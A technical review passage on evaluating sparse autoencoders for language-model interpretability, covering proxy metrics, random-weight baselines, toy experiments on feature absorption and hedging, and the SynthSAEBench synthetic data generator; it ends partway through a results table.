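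The other result comes from three variations on the synthetic data. The correlation between SCR and MCC was +0.90 when the strengths of active features varied more widely, +0.30 when features fired half as often, and −0.10 when they fired 1.5 times as often. Chanin considers this range too wide to be explained by which tasks happened to be chosen. But each variation had only five trained SAEs. The rank correlation between two random rankings of five items has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the choice of SAEs could produce much of the range. The correlation for probing with 16 latents also fell to 0.00 when features fired half as often. Chanin attributes that to the way MCC changed with L0 in those five SAEs and doesn't count it against probing, but he doesn't consider a similar explanation for SCR.

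SCR's correlation with MCC also varied with the batch size of SCR's internal classifiers. It was +0.79 at the default of 16 and +0.54 at 64, measured with one seed and with the damaged SAEs and oracle included.

### The ceiling on probing

Probing has the best record in these tests, but it distinguishes SAEs poorly when the tasks are easy. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE identified single features with an accuracy above 0.99, while MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The accuracies of mediocre and good dictionaries therefore mostly differed by less than 0.01. On 3,000 test examples, an accuracy of 0.99 has a standard error of about 0.002, a fifth of that range.

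This ceiling is less of a concern on language models, where sae-probes scores are around 0.80 with five latents. But we don't know what score a perfect SAE could reach. Some labelled concepts may not correspond to any small set of features, and some labels are probably wrong, so the ceiling could be well below 1.

Probing also tracks MCC, one measure of true quality, much better than it tracks F1, the other. The correlation between F1 and single-feature probing with 16 latents was −0.22. Chanin explains that the classifier can set its own threshold for each latent, so a latent that fires weakly on many wrong inputs still supports an accurate classifier. F1 falls when a latent fires on the wrong inputs, whereas MCC ignores firing. In most of the architectures, F1 fell steadily as L0 rose, while MCC stayed level or rose slightly. Chanin counts a metric as successful if it tracks either measure,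 which is lenient. F1 matters to anyone who wants to treat a latent's firing as a sign that a concept is present, and none of the three metrics tracks it reliably.

The 35 SAEs also differ from one another far more than the variants researchers usually compare. A correlation of +0.87 across five architectures and seven levels of sparsity could occur even if there were no correlation among SAEs of one design at one L0. Chanin did not report correlations within such narrow groups.

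### Deliberately damaged SAEs

Nobody has an oracle for a language model, but a benchmark can still be tested on SAEs that are certain to be bad. Chanin made two damaged copies of the smaller Gemma Scope SAE. In one, he shuffled the decoder so that each latent fired on the same inputs but had another latent's direction. In the other, he replaced the encoder and decoder with random weights and chose a threshold that kept L0 at about 125. The table shows scores averaged over three seeds, from a reduced version of some of the tests.

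| Metric | Original | Shuffled decoder | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder has no effect on probing or autointerp because both scores use the latents' values, which are computed before the decoder runs. A shuffled SAE would be useless for changing a model's behaviour, since increasing the latent for French might push the activation towards sport. The damage would show up immediately in reconstruction, and it does show up in RAVEL and SCR. This is a good reason to report probing together with a score that depends on the decoder.

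TPP also dropped, by 0.042, but with three runs on each side, a drop of that size could be chance. The original SAE's three scores had a standard deviation of 0.029, so the drop has a standard error of about 0.017. Chanin's description of the drop as well outside reseed noise is therefore doubtful.

The fully random SAE scores much worse than the original on every metric except perhaps TPP, but its probing scores are still about 0.74. With 16,000 random latents to choose from, a few will correlate with almost any concept. Training therefore adds only 0.114 to the score on probing with five latents, raising it from 0.744 to 0.858. A new design that raises this score by another 0.01 increases the benefit of training by almost a tenth. Autointerp also has a high floor, since a judge would get 0.71 by always answering "no", slightly more than the random SAE's 0.694.

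*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports each measure of reproducibility next to the value that random dictionaries would produce. For k-sparse probing, a random SAE is a more demanding baseline than SAEBench's raw activation entries, because it gives the probe as many latents to choose from as the trained SAE does.

### Partly random SAEs that score well

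*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, February 2026) found that SAEs with partly random weights scored about as well as fully trained ones on interpretability, probing and causal editing.

The first tests used synthetic data in which known features fired independently of each other. The researchers trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs with settings matched to the data. All but TopK explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. TopK recovered 43%, and 99.9% when the researchers made all features fire equally often. This improvement suggests why explained variance can be misleading. When some features are much more common than others, they account for most of the variance, so an SAE can reconstruct well while ignoring the many rare ones.

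For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B alongside three restricted versions:

- **Frozen Decoder:** the decoder's directions stay at random values, and only the rest of the SAE trains.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- **Frozen Encoder:** the encoder's directions stay random, so a random projection determines when each latent fires, and the decoder trains.

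In the headline results, the restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on autointerp against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 on single-latent probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing (RAVEL's disentangle score). The table gives more detailed results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 160, averaged over three training seeds. Its results for each restricted version are from SAEs with the kind of random starting directions that the researchers used in their main experiments.

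| Version | Explained variance | Probing, k = 1 | Probing, k = 5 | RAVEL disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The headline comparison uses the best restricted version for each metric. Its probing score of 0.69 comes from the Frozen Decoder, which scores only 0.554 on causal editing, and its causal editing score of 0.73 comes from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which scores 0.659 on probing. No restricted version matches the trained SAE on both metrics, and all three do clearly worse at reconstruction and at probing with five latents.

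Noise explains part of the apparent match. The probing score of the fully trained SAE had a standard deviation of 0.026 over three seeds, nearly as large as the headline gap of 0.03, while its explained variance had a standard deviation of 0.001. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether fully trained SAEs beat each restricted version on two layers of Gemma and one of Llama. The difference was statistically significant in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-latent probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. About a third of the probing and editing comparisons were inconclusive. With three seeds each, an inconclusive result is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

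### Why a fully random SAE does so much worse

The fully random SAE in the audit fails clearly where these baselines come close, because more of it is random. Chanin left both the encoder and decoder random, while Korznikov and colleagues restricted one and trained the other.

The shuffled decoder shows that probing and autointerp scores depend only on the encoder, so restricting the decoder can affect them only by changing what the encoder learns. Both versions with a restricted decoder have a fully trained encoder, so it isn't surprising that they do well on these metrics. The Soft-Frozen BatchTopK SAE, for instance, scored 0.88 on autointerp and had latents for expressions about future deadlines and for words that describe kindness.

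The Frozen Encoder is the fair comparison with Chanin's random SAE on probing. With five latents, it scores 0.118 below the fully trained SAE, and its JumpReLU version scores 0.096 below. Chanin's random SAE scored 0.114 below the original. The two studies therefore agree closely on how much a random encoder lowers the probing score, even though they used SAEs of different widths and somewhat different tests. The Frozen Encoder also does badly on autointerp, where only about 30% of its latents score above 0.7 and guessing gives 0.5.

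RAVEL requires the decoder as well, because the software puts the edited reconstruction back into the language model. A fully random SAE returns a vector almost unrelated to the original activation, which ruins the model's answers and gives a score of 0.291. In the Frozen Encoder and Frozen Decoder versions, the trained component partly makes up for the frozen one. These versions explain about half of the variance, enough for the model to keep answering and for some edits to work.

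The Soft-Frozen Decoder, which produced the best RAVEL result, is also much less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point has a perpendicular component of 0.6 (since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1), which training can point toward a feature. Training can therefore raise a latent's cosine similarity with a given feature from about 0.02, which is typical of random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any of the 73,728 latents could align exactly with a given feature is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵, but a partly aligned latent may still be useful for editing.

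They also tested tighter limits. Requiring a similarity of 0.95 lowered explained variance from 0.785 to 0.691, while single-latent probing fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and RAVEL from 0.728 to 0.681. A latent's similarity to a new direction can reach about 0.31 even at that limit. The small drops still support their claim that probing and RAVEL are less sensitive than reconstruction to how freely the decoder can learn.

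RAVEL has a separate problem at the other two sites, where it can hardly distinguish a working SAE from a broken one. An edit that changed none of the model's answers would score 0 for cause and nearly 1 for isolation, for an average close to 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, fully trained SAEs scored about 0.51 and the restricted versions between 0.49 and 0.51. On Llama, one Frozen Decoder SAE failed completely, with an explained variance of zero and a probing accuracy of 0.500, yet it scored 0.485 on RAVEL against 0.527 for the trained SAE. Close RAVEL scores at these sites therefore aren't evidence that random directions are as good as learned ones.

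### What the random baselines imply

Korznikov and colleagues conclude in one version of their abstract that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The conference version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* makes the narrower claim that the metrics are insufficient to certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. Their evidence fits the narrower claim better, because a small gap between a trained SAE and a random one could mean either that training achieved little or that the test can't measure what training achieved.

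Other tests do find large gaps between trained SAEs and controls. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used SAE latents to match equivalent items, such as formal mathematical statements or terms in different languages, giving more weight to rare latents. As a control, the researchers replaced the encoder with a random one of the same width (131,072 latents) and sparsity. They measured performance by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the correct match's rank among the candidates. The trained SAE was significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons, by 0.10 to 0.55 on formal mathematics and by 0.07 to 0.30 on knowledge graphs and terms in different languages. The random encoder did worse than the plain activations on every task. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also points to a causal test on circuits that separates trained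 SAEs from ones with a frozen decoder.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new architecture train all three restricted versions with the same data and settings, and report the gap for each metric. This would show how much of a score comes from learning. It also takes a lot of compute, because each design requires training four SAEs, and each of theirs took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU. Chanin's fully random SAE is a less compute-intensive first step, since it needs no training beyond choosing a threshold. Neither baseline can rank two good designs, since both may score far above it.

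### From synthetic data to language models

The correlations with true quality all come from synthetic data, and a metric that works there may not work on a language model. In the synthetic data, every feature is a direction, and every probing task tests for a feature or a simple combination of features. Nobody knows whether Gemma represents "this biography describes a nurse" in such a simple way. Chanin acknowledges that even a metric that passes all his checks could be biased on language models in ways nobody can measure without ground truth.

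The settings don't transfer directly from synthetic SAEs to language-model SAEs either. Switching off 500 latents removes 12% of a synthetic SAE with 4,096 latents, but only 1.5% of the SAEs with about 33,000 latents in Chanin's training runs. The strongly negative correlation for SCR may therefore reflect a far more drastic intervention than the same setting would be on a language model. SAEBench's comparisons of SCR switch off 20 latents out of as many as 65,000. On the synthetic SAEs, the correlation with MCC was positive up to 20 latents and reached −0.31 at 50. The large lead of Matryoshka SAEs on SCR therefore falls within the range where the metric has some validity if the share of latents matters, but near the edge of that range if the absolute number matters.

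The ranking of architectures can change between experiments on the same synthetic data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on the same data and measured the average similarity between each true feature and its closest latent. With k = 100, TopK scored 0.825 and Matryoshka came last with 0.375. The studies used different measures and training settings, and either difference could affect the ranking.

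Korznikov and colleagues also found that TopK's advantage on synthetic data did not carry over to Gemma-2-2B. On that model, restricted TopK SAEs came about as close to their fully trained version as restricted SAEs of the other designs did to theirs. The researchers attribute TopK's advantage to their simplified synthetic setup.

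## What small synthetic experiments show and why they cannot rank designs

Researchers were testing SAEs on synthetic data before Chanin used it to check a benchmark. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso observe that nearly all work on SAE architectures includes a synthetic experiment, usually a very small one. Researchers pick a handful of feature directions and decide how often each feature fires. They make each activation by randomly selecting which features fire and adding up their directions. They then train an SAE on millions of these activations and compare its latents directly with the features.

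These toy experiments are useful for showing how SAE training goes wrong, because a few features are enough to reveal the mechanism. Papers also use them to argue that a new design beats older ones, but they are much weaker evidence for that.

### How sparsity rewards absorption

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named feature absorption and reproduced it with four features, represented as perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. One feature fired on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each, always at strength 1. The SAE had four latents, one per feature, and recovered all four features perfectly when they fired independently.

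The researchers then restricted the second feature to inputs where the first one also fired, and changed nothing else. The second feature still fired on 5% of inputs. A feature for the word "short" has this relation to a feature for words that start with S. The SAE now got both features wrong. The latent for the parent (the general feature) stopped firing whenever the child (the specific one) was present, and the child's latent had a direction that combined the two. The SAE still recovered the two unrelated features perfectly.

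The arithmetic is easy to follow if the child fires on 10% of inputs. Let p be the parent's direction and c the child's. A faithful SAE has one latent for each:

| Input | Share of inputs | Faithful SAE | Absorbing SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 75% | none | none |
| p | 15% | parent latent | parent latent |
| p + c | 10% | both latents | child latent |

The faithful SAE has an L0 of 0.15 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 = 0.35, while the absorbing SAE has an L0 of 0.25. The absorbing SAE changes the parent latent's encoder direction from p to p − c, so the latent computes 1 − 1 = 0 on the input p + c. It also changes the child latent's decoder direction from c to p + c, so this latent alone reconstructs the whole input. Both SAEs reconstruct every input exactly, so the absorbing SAE looks better on a plot of reconstruction against L0, even though its parent latent fails to fire on p + c and its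 child latent has the wrong decoder direction.

Training can reach this solution gradually. Let δ be the degree of absorption, with encoder direction p − δc for the parent latent and decoder direction c + δp for the child latent. Reconstruction is exact for any δ from 0 to 1. On p + c, the two latents have the values 1 − δ and 1, so the average L1 penalty is:

0.15 × 1 + 0.10 × (2 − δ) = 0.35 − 0.10δ

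Each small step towards absorption therefore lowers the loss, even though L0 stays at 0.35 until δ reaches 1. In this proof, the child's decoder direction can grow longer. Many SAEs fix its length at one, so the child latent must fire more strongly to compensate, but the average penalty still falls from 0.35 to 0.29.

Absorption still occurs when the toy model is less tidy. When Chanin and colleagues varied the parent feature's strength, the parent latent fired alongside the child at only 0.22 when the true strength was 1.00, and not at all when it was 0.75. When 5% of the child's firings came without the parent, the parent latent fired at 0.67 on inputs with both features and at 1.00 on inputs with the parent alone.

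The researchers also looked for absorption in language models, using the first letters of words, and found it in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. One Gemma Scope SAE has a latent that detects words starting with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81, but on "short" a latent for that specific word fires instead. The "short" latent's direction overlaps with the starts-with-S direction only about a fifth as much as the main latent's does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it supplies a similar amount of the signal. Switching off the "short" latent strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. After the researchers removed the starts-with-S component from its direction, switching it off had no significant effect.

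### How reconstruction rewards hedging

Absorption requires a latent for each of the two features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies SAEs with too few latents, starting with a single latent and two perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features fired independently, the latent matched the more frequent one. When they were related, the latent also included part of the other feature.

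The parent and child from the example above show why. If the only latent points along p, it reconstructs p exactly but misses c whenever the child fires, for an average squared error of 0.10. Suppose the latent is instead tilted towards the child, with direction 0.89p + 0.45c. It then reconstructs p as 0.8p + 0.4c, and p + c as 1.2p + 0.6c. The squared error is 0.2 in both cases, and since the parent fires on a quarter of inputs, the average is 0.05. The tilted latent halves the error and fires on the same inputs, so L0 remains 0.25. No other single direction gives a lower error in an SAE without offsets.

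The researchers call this "feature hedging". The sparsity term in the loss causes absorption and the reconstruction term causes hedging, so both terms can favour the wrong latents.

Hedging does not require a strict hierarchy between features. In one version of the toy model, the second feature fired on 20% of inputs with the first feature and on 10% of inputs without it. The SAE's single latent mixed the two features when the L1 penalty was weak. A strong penalty prevented this because it discourages a mixed latent from firing on inputs that contain only the second feature. In another version, the second feature was less likely to fire when the first was present. The latent acquired a negative component of the second feature, which no penalty prevented. Adding a second latent stopped the mixing in both versions. It would not help with a parent and child feature, because an SAE with two latents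 shows absorption instead.

Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in Gemma-2-2B by training SAEs of different widths, adding 64 latents to each and continuing training. If an old latent had been hedging, it should lose some of the direction that a new latent now covers. They measured how far the old decoder directions moved within the space spanned by the new ones, compared with random directions. As a control, they trained a copy without the extra latents. Hedging was much more severe in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still occurred at 65,536. In one example, they added a single latent, which came to represent links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction represented "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links.

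This is a problem for Matryoshka SAEs, whose first few latents must reconstruct the activation on their own and so behave like a very narrow SAE. The design reduces absorption but increases hedging. The two errors push the parent latent's encoder in opposite directions, so the researchers tried to cancel them out by reducing the weight of the inner groups in the loss. In a toy model with one parent and three equally frequent children, a weight of 0.25 gave a nearly perfect SAE. When the children had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all three.

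The toy experiment suggested an improvement, but the researchers had to use the usual proxy metrics to test whether it helped on Gemma-2-2B. With ten training runs per setting, giving each group about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved TPP and k-sparse probing over both standard Matryoshka and ordinary SAEs. SCR, however, was higher at larger weights. The researchers expected SCR and TPP to measure the same thing and could not fully explain why the two metrics gave different results.

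### Why a win on toy data is weak evidence

The table compares the data in four toy experiments. The last two come from the papers that introduced Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs.

| Experiment | Features | Dimensions | Average number active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | 4 | 50 | 0.40 |
| Hedging (parent and child) | 2 | 50 | 0.30 |
| Matryoshka | 20 | 20 | 1.23 |
| Matching Pursuit | 20 | 20 | 1.36 |

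The SAEs in SAEBench have thousands of latents and an L0 of at least 20.

On the simplest toy data, any reasonable design should score almost perfectly, because the data nearly meet the strict conditions in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* under which good reconstruction implies the right latents. In the absorption toy with independent features, only about 4% of inputs contain two or more features, and the other conditions hold exactly. Two designs would probably tie there even if one were much better on a language model. Adding a hierarchy makes the task harder, but the results are still coarse, because with 20 features the share that an SAE recovers can only change in steps of 5 percentage points.

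All four toys also have at least as many dimensions as features, so the feature directions can all be perpendicular. A dot product then gives each feature's true strength, whatever else is active. The readout for French legal text in the first section went wrong only because three features shared two dimensions. Handling such overlap is the main reason to train an SAE, and we can't use a toy without it to tell which design handles it best.

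The Matching Pursuit toy experiment also lacks rare features. Its most frequent features fire on 20% of inputs and its least frequent on 4%. Training uses 3 million samples, so even the least frequent feature appears about 120,000 times. Unequal frequencies can matter a great deal, as they did for TopK in the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues.

A toy SAE usually has as many latents as there are features, whereas an SAE on a language model almost certainly has fewer. This difference can distort comparisons between designs. In the toy setting, an ordinary SAE can avoid hedging entirely while the inner groups of a Matryoshka SAE still hedge, but on a language model both designs would hedge.

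Some designs are hard to test on such small data. A TopK SAE needs a whole number k, and no whole number suits inputs with an average of 1.36 features. Chanin and colleagues needed a larger toy example with 12 features to test absorption in a BatchTopK SAE, because an SAE with few latents learns the wrong features when k is relatively large.

### Two toys with different winners

Researchers usually build their own toy data and often include the structure that their method exploits. Bussmann and colleagues designed Matryoshka SAEs to prevent absorption, so they arranged their 20 features in a tree in which a child fires only with its parent. An ordinary ReLU SAE with 20 latents absorbed the parents into the children, while a Matryoshka SAE of the same size recovered the features, apart from some small overlaps between latents.

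Costa and colleagues adapted this experiment, using the same code, for *From Flat to Hierarchical*. Their tree has 11 top-level features, three of which have three children each. Every input contains exactly one top-level feature, and 36% of inputs also contain one of its children. They added BatchTopK and their own Matching Pursuit SAE to the comparison and varied how much features with the same parent overlap.

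The ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed feature absorption. The Matryoshka SAE sometimes avoided it, but it gave sibling latents partly opposing directions, and some of its training runs failed. Matching Pursuit recovered the features when siblings had a cosine similarity of 0 or 0.3. At 0.9, it still separated parents from children but no longer reproduced the similarity between siblings.

Matryoshka SAEs thus succeeded in one paper and fell short in the other, on very similar data. The papers may disagree partly over how to count the same small errors, which Bussmann and colleagues treated as minor and Costa and colleagues measured as a failure. Hedging could explain these errors, because sibling features never fire together, and in the toy experiment on hedging, a latent acquired a negative component of a feature that tended to be absent when its own feature was present. Neither paper tested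 this explanation.

The second toy experiment suits Matching Pursuit particularly well. A parent feature and its child fire together but are always perpendicular, and only features that never fire together overlap. An SAE with the right directions can therefore subtract one active feature and be left with exactly the other. Matching Pursuit could also keep adding latents until the remaining error was small, whereas the other designs had to meet a target L0 of 1.36. Costa and colleagues write that they did not set out to propose a "superior" architecture, and they warn that theirs may do poorly on features without a hierarchy.

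Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs fared very differently on language models. At an L0 of 40 on Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05 for Matryoshka SAEs and 0.49 for BatchTopK SAEs, so the toy experiment had correctly predicted a large effect. Matching Pursuit's advantage did not carry over to k-sparse probing, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that these SAEs recovered true features poorly on much larger synthetic data. Each design had performed best in its own paper's toy experiment, so those experiments alone could not show which advantage would hold in later tests.

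### Known features from board games

Another approach is to study a real network whose task makes some of its features easy to guess. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) uses two small language models, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random Othello games. Each model is given only a list of moves, but the chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and simple classifiers can read the positions of the pieces from either model's activations. The models therefore seem to represent the board.

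This gives researchers a list of properties to look for. For chess, the basic list has 768 entries, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares, such as "there is a knight on f3". The Othello list has 128. The team added strategic properties for chess, such as whether a piece is pinned. They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and scored them in two ways.

Coverage finds the latent that best detects each property and averages the F1 scores of these latents. Board reconstruction uses all the latents that are at least 95% precise for some property and tests how well they jointly predict the whole board. The two scores can differ considerably. Suppose a latent fires only on one common arrangement, which accounts for half of all positions with a white king on g1. Its precision for that property is 1 and its recall is 0.5, so its F1 score is 0.67. If a second latent fires only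 on the other half, board reconstruction will identify the king every time, but coverage for that property will still be 0.67.

Karvonen and colleagues found latents for single pieces and for more abstract properties, such as a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board. They used the scores to test p-annealing, their own training method. It replaces the L1 penalty with the sum of zᵖ over the latent activations z and lowers p from 1 to 0.2 during training, which brings the penalty closer to a count of active latents. P-annealing improved on standard training and matched Gated SAEs, which need more compute.

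The same paper introduced both the method and the scores that favoured it, as in the toy experiments. Neither P-annealing nor Gated SAEs stood out later in SAEBench, so the board-game tests had not identified a clear winner.

The list of properties is also incomplete. It contains the properties chess players would think of, and the researchers acknowledge that their scores are sensitive to such preconceptions. A classifier may be able to read a piece's position even if the model doesn't use a separate direction for it. An SAE that found the model's own, less familiar way of representing a position could score badly. General text has no equivalent of the 64 squares, which let researchers define hundreds of properties and label every input automatically.

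### A supervised dictionary for one task

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) uses a general language model, GPT-2 Small, but only one kind of sentence. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had traced how GPT-2 Small does this. Three attributes describe each sentence: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of the two comes first.

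Because the researchers could label these attributes, they could compute a direction for each value, such as "the repeated name is John". They call this set of directions a supervised dictionary. Before using it as a standard, they checked that it preserved the model's performance on the task, that editing its directions changed the model's answers as intended, and that the directions had the expected meanings.

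They then gave SAEs comparable tests. An SAE can pass the editing test even if none of its latents matches any of the three attributes, as long as a few latents are enough to make each edit. To change the repeated name, for example, the software searches for a small set of latents to remove from the activation and another set to add, and it may choose different latents for each sentence.

SAEs trained on ordinary web text and SAEs trained only on these sentences both learned interpretable latents, but neither kind controlled the model as well as the supervised dictionary. The SAEs trained on the task sentences needed fewer changes per edit. Makelov and colleagues also found two new failures. In the first, which they call feature occlusion, the SAE tended to learn only the stronger of two attributes, even when the difference in strength was slight. In the second, it tended to split a binary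 attribute into many latents that were hard to interpret. They reproduced both failures in toy models, which were again useful for isolating a mechanism.

The supervised dictionary is a demanding standard because it proves that a better decomposition exists for this task. But the study compared SAEs with that standard, and one set of training data with another, not one architecture with another. A design that did well would have shown only that it handles two names and their order. Repeating the exercise for another task requires a list of every relevant attribute of the prompt, and evidence that the model's internal computation fits the list. The researchers could check this because others had already studied their task in detail. Few tasks have been studied that closely, and nobody could write such a list for all the text a language model can process.

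## Large synthetic data with known features

In the toy experiments, every feature is known, but the data lacks most of what makes a language model's activations hard to decompose. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to add these difficulties while keeping every feature known. The toolkit generates activations from thousands of overlapping features that fire at very different rates and depend on one another. They also published a standard generator, SynthSAEBench-16k, so that researchers can compare designs on the same data. Chanin later used it to audit the proxy metrics.

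### How the generator makes one activation

SynthSAEBench-16k has 16,384 features in a space of 768 dimensions. Each feature is a random unit vector, and a short optimization pushes the vectors slightly further apart. To make an activation, the software selects which features fire and how strongly, then adds up their vectors, scaled by those strengths.

It first draws a number for every feature from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Feature i is a candidate to fire if its number exceeds a threshold:

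τ_i = Φ⁻¹(1 − p_i)

Here p_i is the intended firing rate, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the bell curve. A feature with a rate of 40% has a threshold of 0.25, and one with a rate of 0.05% has a threshold of 3.29.

Some features should tend to fire together, so the draws have a correlation matrix Σ. A full matrix would have 268 million entries. The software builds it from a much smaller matrix F, which holds 25 random numbers per feature, each with a standard deviation of 0.1:

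Σ = FFᵀ + diag(δ)

The values in δ keep every variance at 1. The correlations are weak: each is a sum of 25 products with a standard deviation of 0.01, so its typical size is √25 × 0.01 = 0.05.

The software then applies the rules of a hierarchy made up of 128 trees, each with a root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. That makes 85 features per tree and 10,880 in total, and the other 5,504 features belong to no tree. A feature below the root can fire only if its parent does. Siblings exclude each other, so if several pass their thresholds, the software keeps one at random. These rules would make the lower features fire too rarely, so the software raises their sampling rates.

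The software draws a strength for each feature that is still active from that feature's own normal distribution and sets negative values to zero. The means range from 5.0 for the most common feature to 4.0 for the rarest. The software then multiplies a child's strength by its parent's strength divided by the parent's mean, so a child's strength rises with its parent's. The activation is the sum of each active feature's direction multiplied by its strength, plus a constant offset.

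The generator's features have no meanings, so the names in this example are only for illustration. Suppose "dog" fires on 25% of inputs and has two children, "retriever" and "poodle", which should each fire on 5%. Each child should therefore fire 20% of the time when "dog" does, and the software samples it at 24% to allow for exclusion. The thresholds are 0.67 for "dog" and 0.71 for each child. If the draws are 1.1, 0.9 and 0.8, all three features pass, and exclusion might randomly remove "poodle". If the strength drawn for "dog" is 6, against a mean of 5, and the strength drawn for "retriever" is 4.5, the final strength of "retriever" is 4.5 × 6/5, or 5.4. The activation is the sum of 6 times the "dog" direction, 5.4 times the "retriever" direction, and the contributions of any other features that fire.

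Firing rates follow a power law, from 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest. About 34 features are active on an average input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training on 200 million activations, in which even the rarest feature should appear about 100,000 times.

They also recommend SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because SAEs trained on language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features. About 25 of the 34 features active in a typical activation are among the 4,096 most common, which leaves about nine that the SAE has no room for. Training takes 15 to 20 minutes on one H100 GPU, compared with about two hours for an ordinary SAE on Gemma-2-2B in *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*.

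### How much the features overlap

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure superposition by finding each feature's largest absolute cosine similarity with any other feature and averaging the results. They report about 0.15 for SynthSAEBench-16k, whereas their approximation for N features in D dimensions, √(ln N / D), gives 0.11.

The approximation seems to lack a factor of two. The dot product of two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√D, or 0.036 here, and the largest of N draws from a bell curve is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations from the mean. The estimate should therefore be √(2 ln N / D), which gives 0.16. This is slightly high at this size, and a more exact calculation gives 0.15. This doesn't affect the data, but anyone who used the published approximation to design a new generator would underestimate the overlap by more than a quarter.

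Interference from 34 active features adds up, even though an overlap of 0.15 is small. If we read an absent feature by taking the dot product of its direction with the activation, each active feature contributes its strength, about 4.7, times a random overlap. The total has a standard deviation of √34 × 4.7 × 0.036, or about 1, while a feature that is present adds 4 to 5. A threshold halfway between zero and that strength would wrongly detect an absent feature about 1% of the time. With 4,096 latents, that is about 40 false activations per input, compared with 25 correct ones. An SAE can reduce these errors by raising its thresholds, which makes it miss weak firings, or by learning encoder directions that avoid the worst interference.

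### Two measures of recovery

Because the features are known, the software can compare an SAE with them directly. The MCC is the average similarity between latents and the features paired with them one to one. For an SAE with L latents, no more than there are features, it is:

MCC = (1/L) Σ |w_j · d_m(j)|

Here w_j is the direction of latent j and d_m(j) is the direction of its paired feature, both with length one.

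Ground-truth F1 compares each latent's firing with that of the feature whose direction is most similar to the latent's. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's firings on which the latent also fires. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), averaged over latents.

Suppose there are three perpendicular features and 100 inputs. A parent p fires on 25 inputs, its child c fires on 10 of those, and an unrelated feature u fires on 10 inputs. An SAE has these three latents:

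| Direction | Match | Similarity | Fires on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | p | 1.0 | 15 inputs with p but not c | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.6p + 0.8c | c | 0.8 | 10 inputs with c | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| u | u | 1.0 | 10 inputs with u and 30 others | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The MCC is 0.93 and the average F1 is 0.72. The child's latent fires on exactly the right inputs but has the wrong direction, which lowers only the MCC. The latent for u has the right direction, so firing on 30 wrong inputs lowers only the F1.

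F1 also allows several latents to match the same feature, so an SAE with many copies of one good latent could score well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore also report uniqueness, the number of different features matched divided by the number of latents.

### Results for five architectures

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained standard L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs at seven values of L0 from 15 to 45, with five seeds each. For the L1 and JumpReLU SAEs, the software adjusted the sparsity penalty during training until L0 reached its target, which removes the L0 mismatches that complicate comparisons on language models. The table gives their averages from the benchmark's website for two values of L0.

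| Architecture | F1, L0 = 25 | MCC, L0 = 25 | Explained variance, L0 = 25 | F1, L0 = 20 | MCC, L0 = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
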